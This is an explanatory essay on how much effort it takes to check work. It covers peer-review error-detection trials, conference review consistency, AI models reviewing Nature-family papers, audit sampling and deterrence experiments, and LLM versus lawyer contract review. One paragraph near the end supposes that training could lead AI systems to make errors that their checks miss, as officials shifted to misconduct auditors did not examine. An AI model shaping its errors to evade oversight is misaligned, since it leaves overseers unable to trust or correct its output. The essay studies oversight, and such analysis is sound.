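Bodkin and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to question AI developers' staff about samples of their own work, without letting them use AI to answer. If a quarter of a company's projects had nobody who properly understood them, auditing 17 projects chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Nobody has tried this yet at a leading AI company. The audits would test only whether people understand the code, and someone who understands a program can still miss a flaw in it.

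## Peer review of research papers

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks two or more researchers in the same field to read it and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. These referees spend far less time on the paper than its authors do. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, referees took just under two hours on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a summary of several such trials. OpenAI's graders spent about as long on deliverables that took an expert less than a day to produce, but a research paper can take months or years.

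If three referees spend two hours each on a paper that took one person a year, the verification ratio is about 0.0035, nearly 80 times lower than in GDPval. In two hours, a referee can read the authors' account of the work but can't repeat much of the work itself.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Researchers have measured how often referees miss errors by planting errors in papers, as they have for code review. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues reported a test in which the referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* received a report of an invented trial of a migraine drug. In the same year Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment in which they added eight weaknesses to a real paper that a medical journal had accepted. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, planted errors in three published reports of randomised trials and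 sent them, one at a time, to about 600 *BMJ* referees. Their 2008 paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, gives the average number of planted errors that referees found in each report.

| Test paper | Major errors inserted | Found by the average referee | Miss rate, by errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented migraine trial | 10 | 3.4 | 66% |
| Accepted paper with added weaknesses | 8 | 2 | 75% |
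| *BMJ*, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 71% |
| *BMJ*, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 70% |
| *BMJ*, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 67% |

In Baxt's experiment, 68% of the referees also failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

A referee can reject a paper without finding every error. In the *BMJ* trial, referees without training found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, so they missed 76% of them. But 76% of these referees also recommended rejection, which the researchers considered the right answer, so the miss rate was only 24% when measured by recommendations instead of errors. Some referees may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejection.

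That lower figure depends on the paper having nine major errors. Suppose a paper has only one, and each referee has a 71% chance of missing it. Even if their misses were independent, three referees would all miss it 36% of the time. Missed errors will also stay in the paper if the editor asks for a revision, because the authors will correct only the two or three that a referee mentions.

The *BMJ* test was unusual in that the referees knew they were in a study, and some found the original article online. Those who did either assumed the paper must be good or looked harder for what had changed. But one of Godlee's groups believed they were reviewing an ordinary submission, and they did no better or worse than the rest. Referees seem to miss a lot in genuine papers too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of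 the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Training helped a little. Some of the *BMJ* referees attended a full-day workshop and others received a package to study at home. Two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 errors in the second paper and the home-study group found 3.14, against 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, the gap had shrunk to between 0.5 and 0.7 of an error and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the referees' earlier scores. About four in five participants had expected their reviews to improve. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. In the code review experiment, one sentence about security had a much larger effect, perhaps because reviewers then knew which kind of defect to look for.

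Hiding the authors' names did even less to improve error detection. In Godlee's experiment, the groups found between 1.7 and 2.1 of the eight weaknesses on average, whether or not they knew who had written the paper or had to sign their reports. Referees who didn't see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. An earlier trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), found slightly better reviews when names were hidden (3.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale), but two trials in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* found no significant difference. Hiding names could still make decisions fairer, which a count of errors can't measure.

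### Two committees, one paper

Machine learning conferences have also tested whether a second set of referees would reach the same decision. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, gave 166 papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of them (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

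Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same share at random. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. The committees overlapped even less on the most prestigious slots, which were talks and special mentions. One committee chose 29 papers for these and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

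A disagreement rate can't show that referees miss errors, though these figures are often quoted as evidence that they do. Suppose 10% of papers contain a serious error and two committees agree about everything else. If each committee independently misses 10% of the errors, exactly one of them will catch the error in 18% of the flawed papers, so they will disagree on 1.8% of all papers. They will also disagree on 1.8% if each misses 90% of the errors, and on none if each misses every error.

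Committees can also disagree without either having missed anything. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of the answers, the senior reviewers said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, experts differed over how much a contribution or a limitation mattered. But sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers for a "fatal flaw" after one committee had accepted them.

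Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into the quality that referees agree on, the referee's general leniency, and the referee's personal opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, the variances of the other two parts were 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion.

This probably understates the disagreement. With these variances, the average scores of two committees of three should have a correlation of

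1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, but that is the prediction for two single referees. The gap may arise because referees on the same committee discuss the paper and their scores converge, which the model counts as agreement about quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes the same bias in estimates from another conference's public scores.

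Greater agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but they had some correlation among rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this result fits the idea that referees are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

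### What a referee can't see on the page

A referee can check by reading whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the statistical test suits the study, and whether the references exist and support the claims. Even these checks take time that many referees don't spend. The 2021 NeurIPS review form asked referees to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and each of the three lowest ratings included a statement that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, writes in an essay reposted as CrossFit's *Peer Review* that referees extremely rarely ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check every reference.

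Other defects don't show on the page. The analysis of an invented data set can be flawless. If a program contains a bug, the paper will describe what the authors meant it to do. A referee needs the data or the code to find such problems. Even with those, someone may have to repeat an experiment to tell whether its result was a fluke or depended on something peculiar to one laboratory.

In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, the Center for Open Science and the company Science Exchange tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers between 2013 and 2021. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers for about $2 million, or roughly $87,000 per paper. Three two-hour peer reviews of one paper would cost $600 at $100 an hour.

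Much of the difficulty came before any laboratory work. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to plan a repeat without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors gave no help or didn't reply.

Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller. Only 40% of these repeats met at least three of five criteria for success, although all the papers had passed peer review. A repeat can fail even if the original finding was right. The second team may use slightly different cells or lack some skill, and an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. But chance misses can't easily explain such a large drop in the median.

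Replication therefore has a verification ratio of about one, or more if the checkers first have to reconstruct the method. It can still be worth the money. Suppose half of such papers would fail to replicate and replication was always accurate. Spending $87,000 to replicate a paper would then be worthwhile if relying on a wrong result would waste more than about $174,000. A drug company planning a clinical trial has far more than that at stake. Replicating a paper that few people will ever use would be a poor use of the money.

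### More papers to referee

Submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, and the AI conference AAAI received 22,977 for the main track of its 2026 meeting. Much of the growth came before AI systems could write a plausible paper, but they have since made papers much easier to produce.

Growth alone doesn't seem to have made decisions more random. Huang estimates from ICLR's public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. When tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the method somewhat understates disagreement. Referees could also be missing more errors even if disagreement is steady, as the earlier example showed.

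Peer review misses some errors, including invented references. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and reported 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers. These had got past several referees, although anyone can look up a reference in a minute or so. A false reference doesn't mean that a paper's results are wrong, but referees who don't make such a simple check are unlikely to be making harder ones.

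Some referees also leave the reading to AI. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, cites a report that AI generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

Ma mainly argues that the effort of writing a paper used to keep much unreliable work from reaching referees, and that AI has removed most of that effort without making papers comparably easier to check. Suppose a journal receives 80 sound papers and 20 seriously flawed ones. Its referees accept all the sound papers and, like the untrained *BMJ* referees, miss 24% of the flawed ones. About 6% of the accepted papers will be flawed. If AI adds another 100 flawed papers and the referees are just as careful, that share rises to about 26%, and the referees have twice as much to read.

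Venues have begun to limit submissions. In October 2025 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, began requiring survey articles in computer science to pass peer review first, because AI had made it so quick to write articles without new results. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's moderators, but it sends the same articles to referees elsewhere.

Ma doubts that better AI checkers would be enough, because paper mills, which sell papers to researchers who need publications, can exploit any system that rewards plausible work. One improvement in AI writing can also lead to thousands of extra papers, each of which even a better checker still has to examine.

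Ma instead wants authors to supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram-like file that lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which evidence supports which claim. A referee could then check one short argument at a time without reconstructing the reasoning from the text. The idea comes from large Lean projects, in which mathematicians divide a theorem into small pieces that different people can work on.

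A blueprint would be less reliable than a Lean proof, as Ma accepts, because no kernel can confirm that an experiment supports a claim. If a blueprint took ten hours to write and saved each careful reader half an hour, it would need 20 such readers to make up the time, and most papers don't have that many. The effort of writing one could discourage careless submissions, but only until AI can write a convincing blueprint for a bad paper. A seeded-error trial in which only half of the referees received the blueprint would show whether it helps them find more errors.

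### AI reviews of Nature-family papers

AI might also reduce the effort of checking by doing some of the refereeing. The most detailed comparison of AI and human reviewers is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (May 2026). They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original reviews were public. Three AI models reviewed the versions that the human referees had seen. The models could also open the supplementary files and submitted code, run programs and search the web.

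The researchers then split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists, each assessing papers in their own field, judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human referee for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
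|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee is statistically significant.

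The comparison probably favors the models, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, and a reviewer who has to pick five will naturally leave out the trivial ones. Kim and colleagues, however, call the limit a stricter bar for AI. Human referees averaged nearly nine criticisms and included minor corrections that authors may well want. Across all the papers, the best human referees made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did.

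When human referees reviewed the same paper, about 26% of one referee's criticisms also appeared in another's review. If referees worked independently and all problems were equally easy to spot, this overlap would mean that each finds about 26% of the problems, close to the 25% to 34% in the seeded-error experiments. The match may be partly luck, since referees also disagree about what counts as a problem. But the low overlap suggests that an extra referee usually finds something new.

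An AI reviewer can serve as that extra referee. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Adding several AI reviewers helps less, because they tend to repeat each other. When two criticisms of the same paper came from different AI models, they made the same point 21% of the time, compared with about 3% when they came from two human referees. Together, the three models raised fewer than half of the points in the human reviews.

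The models were most useful where checking is tedious. In 28 comments, the scientists praised them for reading the submitted code. One paper described a neural network that models electrons in solids. Its central formula multiplied two terms, one for each direction of electron spin, but the paper's written algorithm appeared to multiply two identical terms. GPT-5.2 compared both with the code and pointed out that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who assessed the criticism was impressed and admitted that they rarely read code during a review because it takes too long.

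An AI reviewer ran a small test of another paper's method for solving a set of equations. The program crashed when two of its inputs were too similar, which could easily happen in the long simulations the paper described. The test confirmed this problem more directly than careful reading could have.

Many of the models' mistakes came from not knowing a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The detail was missing, but the experiment's teams at CERN keep such files internally and nobody in the field expects them in a paper. The scientists made 54 comments about problems of this kind. In another 37, they noted that a model had called something missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that an air pollution study did not account for a known bias in its data, although the paper included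 an equation to correct it.

These models are about a year old, and the limit of five criticisms reduced their performance. Kim and colleagues also built an automatic benchmark. On it, GPT-5.4, a later model, raised 27% of the human referees' best points with a limit of five criticisms and 42% with a limit of fifteen. An AI grader judged that about 95% of GPT-5.4's criticisms still met all three standards with the higher limit.

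Someone still has to find the criticisms that are wrong. The scientists in the main study spent 469 hours judging criticisms, or about seven minutes on each. At that rate, checking a typical AI review of four points would take half an hour, a quarter of the time a *BMJ* referee took to review a paper. An editor with only the AI review to check would need longer, because the scientists spread their reading time for each paper over dozens of criticisms. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they also disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct.

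## Auditing by sample

Unlike a referee, who can read the whole paper, an auditor of a large company's accounts can't read every invoice, because there may be millions of them. Auditors therefore check a small part of the records and estimate what it implies for the rest. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, allows some uncertainty when checking everything would cost too much compared with the harm from a wrong conclusion, which is nearly always the case.

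Auditors also need only decide whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on them. Sampling would be of little use if they had to establish that the accounts contained no errors at all.

### Attribute sampling

Auditors use attribute sampling to estimate how often items fail a yes-or-no test. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment, and an auditor wants to know how often staff skip this step. The auditor chooses a confidence level and a tolerable rate, which is the highest share of unapproved payments at which the auditor would still consider the rule to be working. With a tolerable rate of 5%, 95% confidence and no expected errors, the clean-sample bound gives a sample size of 59 payments.

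The PCAOB uses nearly the same numbers as an example. If a random sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, that risk may be too high, because the binomial formula gives a 42% chance of two or fewer deviations in a sample of 60 when the true rate is exactly 5%.

The auditor also needs to estimate the error rate in advance. If staff forget one approval in 100, which is well within the tolerable rate, a sample of 59 will contain at least one deviation 45% of the time, and the company will fail the test. Checking 93 payments and allowing one deviation gives the same 95% confidence but reduces the false alarm rate to 24%.

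### Monetary-unit sampling with a small ledger

Attribute sampling gives a missing approval for $20 the same weight as one for $200,000. To estimate errors in dollars, auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which treats every dollar in the ledger as a separate item. Both methods are still in use. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers audits of the US government, includes examples of each.

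Suppose a company's ledger shows that customers owe it $1,000,000. The auditor sets the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error they can accept, at $50,000, or 5% of the ledger. If they expected no errors, a sample of 60 individual dollars would be enough for 95% confidence that the total error is within that limit. They expect a few thousand dollars of errors, so they sample 100 dollars instead, one from every $10,000.

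To select invoices, the auditor lists them with a running total and picks a random starting point in the first $10,000, here the 4,000th dollar. The auditor then takes every 10,000th dollar after it.

| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Dollars selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500 | $2,500 | None |
| B | $6,000 | $8,500 | 4,000th |
| C | $1,000 | $9,500 | None |
| D | $21,000 | $30,500 | 14,000th and 24,000th |
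| E | $3,000 | $33,500 | None |
| F | $1,000 | $34,500 | 34,000th |

The auditor checks the whole of each invoice that contains a selected dollar, for example by asking the customer to confirm it. An invoice for $1,000 has a one in ten chance of being selected, and one for $6,000 has a six in ten chance. Any invoice for $10,000 or more is certain to be selected.

Suppose the auditor finds two errors. Invoice F is recorded at $1,000 but should be $930, an example from HighBond's audit software guide *Calculating sample size for a monetary unit sample*. It is overstated by 7% of the recorded amount, which auditors call its tainting. Invoice B is recorded at $6,000 but should be $4,500, so its tainting is 25%. Each selected dollar represents $10,000 of the ledger, so the auditor projects errors of $700 and $2,500, or $3,200 in total.

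That is the best estimate, but the sample could have missed other errors. A common way to calculate an upper limit with 95% confidence is

3.00 × $10,000 + 1.75 × $2,500 + 1.55 × $700 = $35,460

The first term is the clean-sample bound of 3/n, converted to dollars. The other two are the amounts that each error found adds to the limit, starting with the largest tainting. The result is below $50,000, so the auditor can accept the ledger. The margin can be much smaller. In an example from HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, the account passes with an upper limit of $28,702.70 and a tolerable misstatement of $29,000.

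If the only error were one fictitious invoice for less than $10,000, the limit would be $47,500 and the ledger would still pass. But the PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of an error as well as its size, and finding fraud ordinarily calls for a broader investigation than finding a mistake. Someone who has invented one invoice may have invented more or altered other records.

The method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. An invoice recorded at $100 instead of $10,000 has only a 1% chance of being selected, and one missing from the ledger has no chance. To find missing sales, an auditor can start from the shipping documents and check that each shipment has an invoice.

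### Why sampling is cheap for large batches

According to the PCAOB's standard, the size of a population has "virtually no effect" on the sample size unless the population is very small. The next table shows how many randomly chosen items must all be good to establish with 95% confidence that less than 1% of a batch is defective.

| Items in the batch | Items to check | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
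| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

Sampling can make a batch much quicker to check than to produce, even when each item takes as long to check as to produce. The verification ratio for a single item is then 1, but checking a sample of about 300 items from a batch of 100,000 gives a ratio of only about 0.003 for the whole batch.

Sampling works only for claims about the defect rate. If one output among 100,000 would be disastrous, a random sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 95,000.

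Frequent small errors are easy to find by sampling. If 3% of invoices have the wrong delivery charge, a sample of 299 will almost certainly include several. To catch rare large errors, auditors check in full any item whose misstatement could exceed the tolerable amount on its own. They can do this because the ledger shows how large each item is. A hospital that samples AI-written patient summaries has no comparable figure for how much harm an error in each summary could cause, since even a short, routine-looking one can contain a fatal mistake.

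Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect. Suppose an employee has slipped 40 forged invoices into 100,000. A sample of 299 has an 11% chance of including at least one, and the auditor may not recognise it as a forgery. If the auditor has a four-in-five chance of missing each forgery in the sample, the chance of discovery falls to about 2%. If the auditor can't recognise any of the forgeries, even checking all 100,000 invoices would find nothing. The PCAOB uses "nonsampling risk" for this and other failures that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

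### What inspections of auditors show

The PCAOB also checks the auditors by inspecting a selection of each large firm's audits every year. It reports the share with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. In the 2025 inspections, the rate for the four largest firms together was 8%, down from 20% in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

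These figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts contain a material misstatement. Accounts may be accurate even if the auditor skipped a check. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate across all audits could be lower.

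More lenient inspections may also explain part of the sudden improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce such a large drop only once in 14,000 times. The post notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private. The post describes its suspicion of lax oversight as speculative, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives a reason for caution, since the rate was only 12% in 2020 before it rose to 26%.

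If the true share of deficient audits were the same as in 2024, inspectors would now be missing at least three in five of them, and nobody outside the PCAOB can rule that out.

Results for other auditors are much worse. The PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, it was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

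### How often auditors discover fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about frauds that employees and executives committed against their own organisations. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. External auditors were the first to detect 2% of the cases, compared with 43% first detected through tips, 15% by internal audit and 13% by management review.

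About 83% of the defrauded organisations had external audits of their accounts. External auditors were the first to find at most about one in 40 of the frauds at these organisations.

External auditors may have failed to find the other 39 for reasons other than carelessness. The median fraud cost $104,000, which is far too small to be material in a large company's accounts, and a typical case lasted 12 months, so many would have gone through only one annual audit. Someone else may also have reported a fraud before the auditors arrived. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for those found through tips, which fits with auditors looking mainly for large misstatements.

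The survey leaves out undiscovered frauds, so it can't give a miss rate. It also leaves out frauds that employees didn't commit because they feared an audit.

### Deterrence by occasional checks

When producers respond to penalties, a check can improve work that nobody inspects. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice that depends on the probability of punishment and its severity. Suppose a contractor gains g by skipping a task, the client checks a share q of the work, a check has a probability d of revealing a skipped task, and the penalty is F. A contractor who cares only about average profit will do the task if

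q × d × F > g

If skipping the task saves the contractor $100, the client checks 2% of the work and a check reveals 80% of skipped tasks, the penalty has to exceed $6,250 to make skipping unprofitable on average. Halving the number of checks would double the required penalty. A large enough penalty lets the client save almost all the cost of checking, but only if the contractor can pay it and a court would enforce it. It also doesn't prevent honest mistakes that the contractor doesn't know how to avoid.

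Robert Townsend showed in 1979 that a contract can also specify when to check. Suppose a business owes a lender $110, and only the owner can see its profits. If the owner pays the $110, the lender has no reason to inspect the books. If the owner claims to have earned only $60, the lender pays for an inspection and takes everything the business earned. An owner who had earned $150 would gain nothing by lying, because the claim would trigger the inspection. The lender therefore has to check only in years when the business earns less than it owes.

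### Road audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit reduces theft in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants of around $8,800. Officials in randomly chosen areas learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine their project. In the other areas, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

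Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on those auditors. Engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other members of the team surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always disappears during construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

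In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing. In villages certain to be audited, about 19% was missing. Across several analyses, Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 for a typical grant. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

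Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages where officials knew the auditors were coming. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural faults, such as incomplete receipts, which rarely prove theft. Criminal prosecution was also rare, but the auditors read their findings at a public meeting, so officials had more to fear from neighbours and voters than from prosecution. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

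The experiment shows that audits that are sure to happen can reduce theft even when formal punishment is weak. The results for rare audits are less encouraging, since officials who faced a 4% chance of being audited stole freely. In audited villages, some officials also benefited by giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

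Auditors respond to incentives too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this worked badly. A factory could choose an auditor known for favourable reports. It paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

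The researchers and the state's regulator tried a different system for two years on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

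Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

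The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together. The changes probably reinforced each other. For example, a factory that can still choose its auditor may prefer a lenient one, even if the regulator repeats some readings.

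American companies also choose and pay their own auditors, and PCAOB inspections serve the same purpose as the engineers' repeat visits. The penalties backing those inspections have weakened. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that PCAOB fines fell by half in 2025, to around $17.6 million, and that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37.

### Sampling the work of AI systems

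An auditor can use the same sampling calculations for AI-written work, even if copies of one model produced the whole batch and share faults. The calculations rely on the sample being drawn at random, so the errors don't need to be independent.

Shared faults can be easier to correct than separate ones. Suppose a model misreads every invoice in Danish kroner, and 500 of the 100,000 invoices in a batch are in kroner. A sample of 299 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can then search for the rest and correct them. If 100 clerks each made a different recurring mistake, the auditor would have to discover each mistake separately.

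A bigger problem is that last month's sample can't show how the defect rate will change in the next batch. If the company opens an office in Denmark and kroner invoices rise to 30% of the total, the defect rate will jump from 0.5% to 30%, because every copy of the model makes the same mistake on them. The auditor could sample each kind of work separately, but 50 kinds would need nearly 15,000 checks, or 15% of the batch, and the auditor would have to take new samples whenever the company changed models.

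Spreading the work across models from different developers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The models in that study are now old, but the pattern suggests that better models won't automatically make more varied errors.

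Deterrence is harder to transfer to AI systems, which have no savings to lose and no neighbours to face at a village meeting. A fine can still lead the company that sells or uses the system to test it more thoroughly or stop using it for risky work. The closest equivalent for the model itself is training, in which developers can reward accurate work and penalise the errors they detect. But training could also favour errors that their checks miss, much as Indonesian officials turned to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't examine.

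The Gujarat design seems easier to apply to people who review AI work. An employer could assign reviewers at random, pay them the same whether they approve or reject, and have someone else repeat a fifth of their reviews without warning. If a repeat review takes as long as the first, the repeats would raise GDPval's verification ratio from 0.27 to about 0.32.

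## Contracts and other legal documents

One bad clause in a contract can cost more than the rest of the deal is worth, so lawyers can't accept a few errors the way an auditor can accept a few wrong invoices. The time it takes to check a legal document depends on what the lawyer needs to know. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a court decision exists or that a contract has a clause on some subject. Working out whether the clauses fit together takes much longer, and nobody can confirm in advance that a contract will protect the client in events no one has foreseen.

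### Four checks on one clause

Suppose a company is buying accounting software for $50,000 a year, and the draft contract includes this clause:

"The Supplier shall indemnify the Customer against all losses arising from any claim that the Software infringes a third party's copyright."

To indemnify someone is to cover their losses. If a software supplier indemnifies a customer and a third party sues the customer because the software contains copied code, the supplier has to pay.

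The supplier's lawyer sends a note with the draft, citing a court decision in which "losses" included legal fees. The customer's lawyer can look up the citation in about a minute, but reading the decision to see whether it supports the point might take half an hour.

The customer's lawyer also has a list of clauses that every software contract must contain. The lawyer can find the indemnity clause in seconds by searching the draft for "indemnify". If the list requires cover for patents as well as copyright, the lawyer can see just as easily that the clause covers only copyright.

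To check whether an indemnity clause fits the rest of a contract, a lawyer has to read the whole contract. For example, a supplier might agree to cover claims against the customer, while a clause twenty pages later limits the supplier's total liability to one year's fees, or $50,000. Both clauses are ordinary. If someone wins $2 million from the customer, the indemnity seems to cover all of it, but the limit probably reduces the supplier's payment to $50,000. A contract with 60 clauses has 1,770 pairs that could conflict, although an experienced lawyer knows which ones to compare.

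Suppose the lawyer notices the conflict and exempts the indemnity from the limit. Five years later the supplier adds an AI feature that writes reports, and a publisher claims that one of the reports copies its text. A court may have to decide whether a claim about the report is a claim about "the Software". The supplier could also be bankrupt by then and unable to pay, however well the indemnity was drafted. The claim that the contract protects the client covers every future dispute, and a lawyer can test it against familiar kinds but can't list all the others.

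### Lawyers and AI on contract review

Most studies of contract review measure how well people find problems from a list. In 2018 LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, compared its product with 20 American lawyers on five non-disclosure agreements. It reported that the lawyers took 92 minutes on average and were 85% accurate, while the software took 26 seconds and was 94% accurate. LawGeex stood to gain from this result, and non-disclosure agreements are short and similar to one another.

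Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) used ten longer purchasing contracts in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*. The researchers also worked for a legal software vendor, Onit. Reviewers received some background on each deal and a list of the client's standards. They had to decide whether the contract met each standard and point to the relevant text. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority decision of a group of senior lawyers.

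| Reviewer | Issues missed | Flagged issues that were wrong | Relevant passages missed | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 16% | 12% | 46% | 56 | $74 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 18% | 7% | 33% | 201 | $37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | 17% | 43% | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 28% | 4% | 34% | 2.1 | $1.24 |

GPT-4 Turbo missed fewer issues than the people did but raised more false ones. Both were much worse at finding the relevant passages than at identifying issues, and anyone confirming an issue without the passage must search the contract for it.

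The senior lawyers agreed with each other less than the junior lawyers did. A junior lawyer who "missed" an issue may therefore have given the same answer as a senior lawyer in the minority. The outsourced reviewers all gave identical answers, so they missed the same 18% of issues, and a second outsourced reviewer would have caught nothing more than the first.

Martin and colleagues claim that models costing two cents per contract save 99.97% compared with junior lawyers. More than a quarter of the issues those models raised were wrong, and the calculation leaves out the cost of having a person check the output. At the paper's rates, a 20-minute check by a senior lawyer would cost about $35, or 140 times as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

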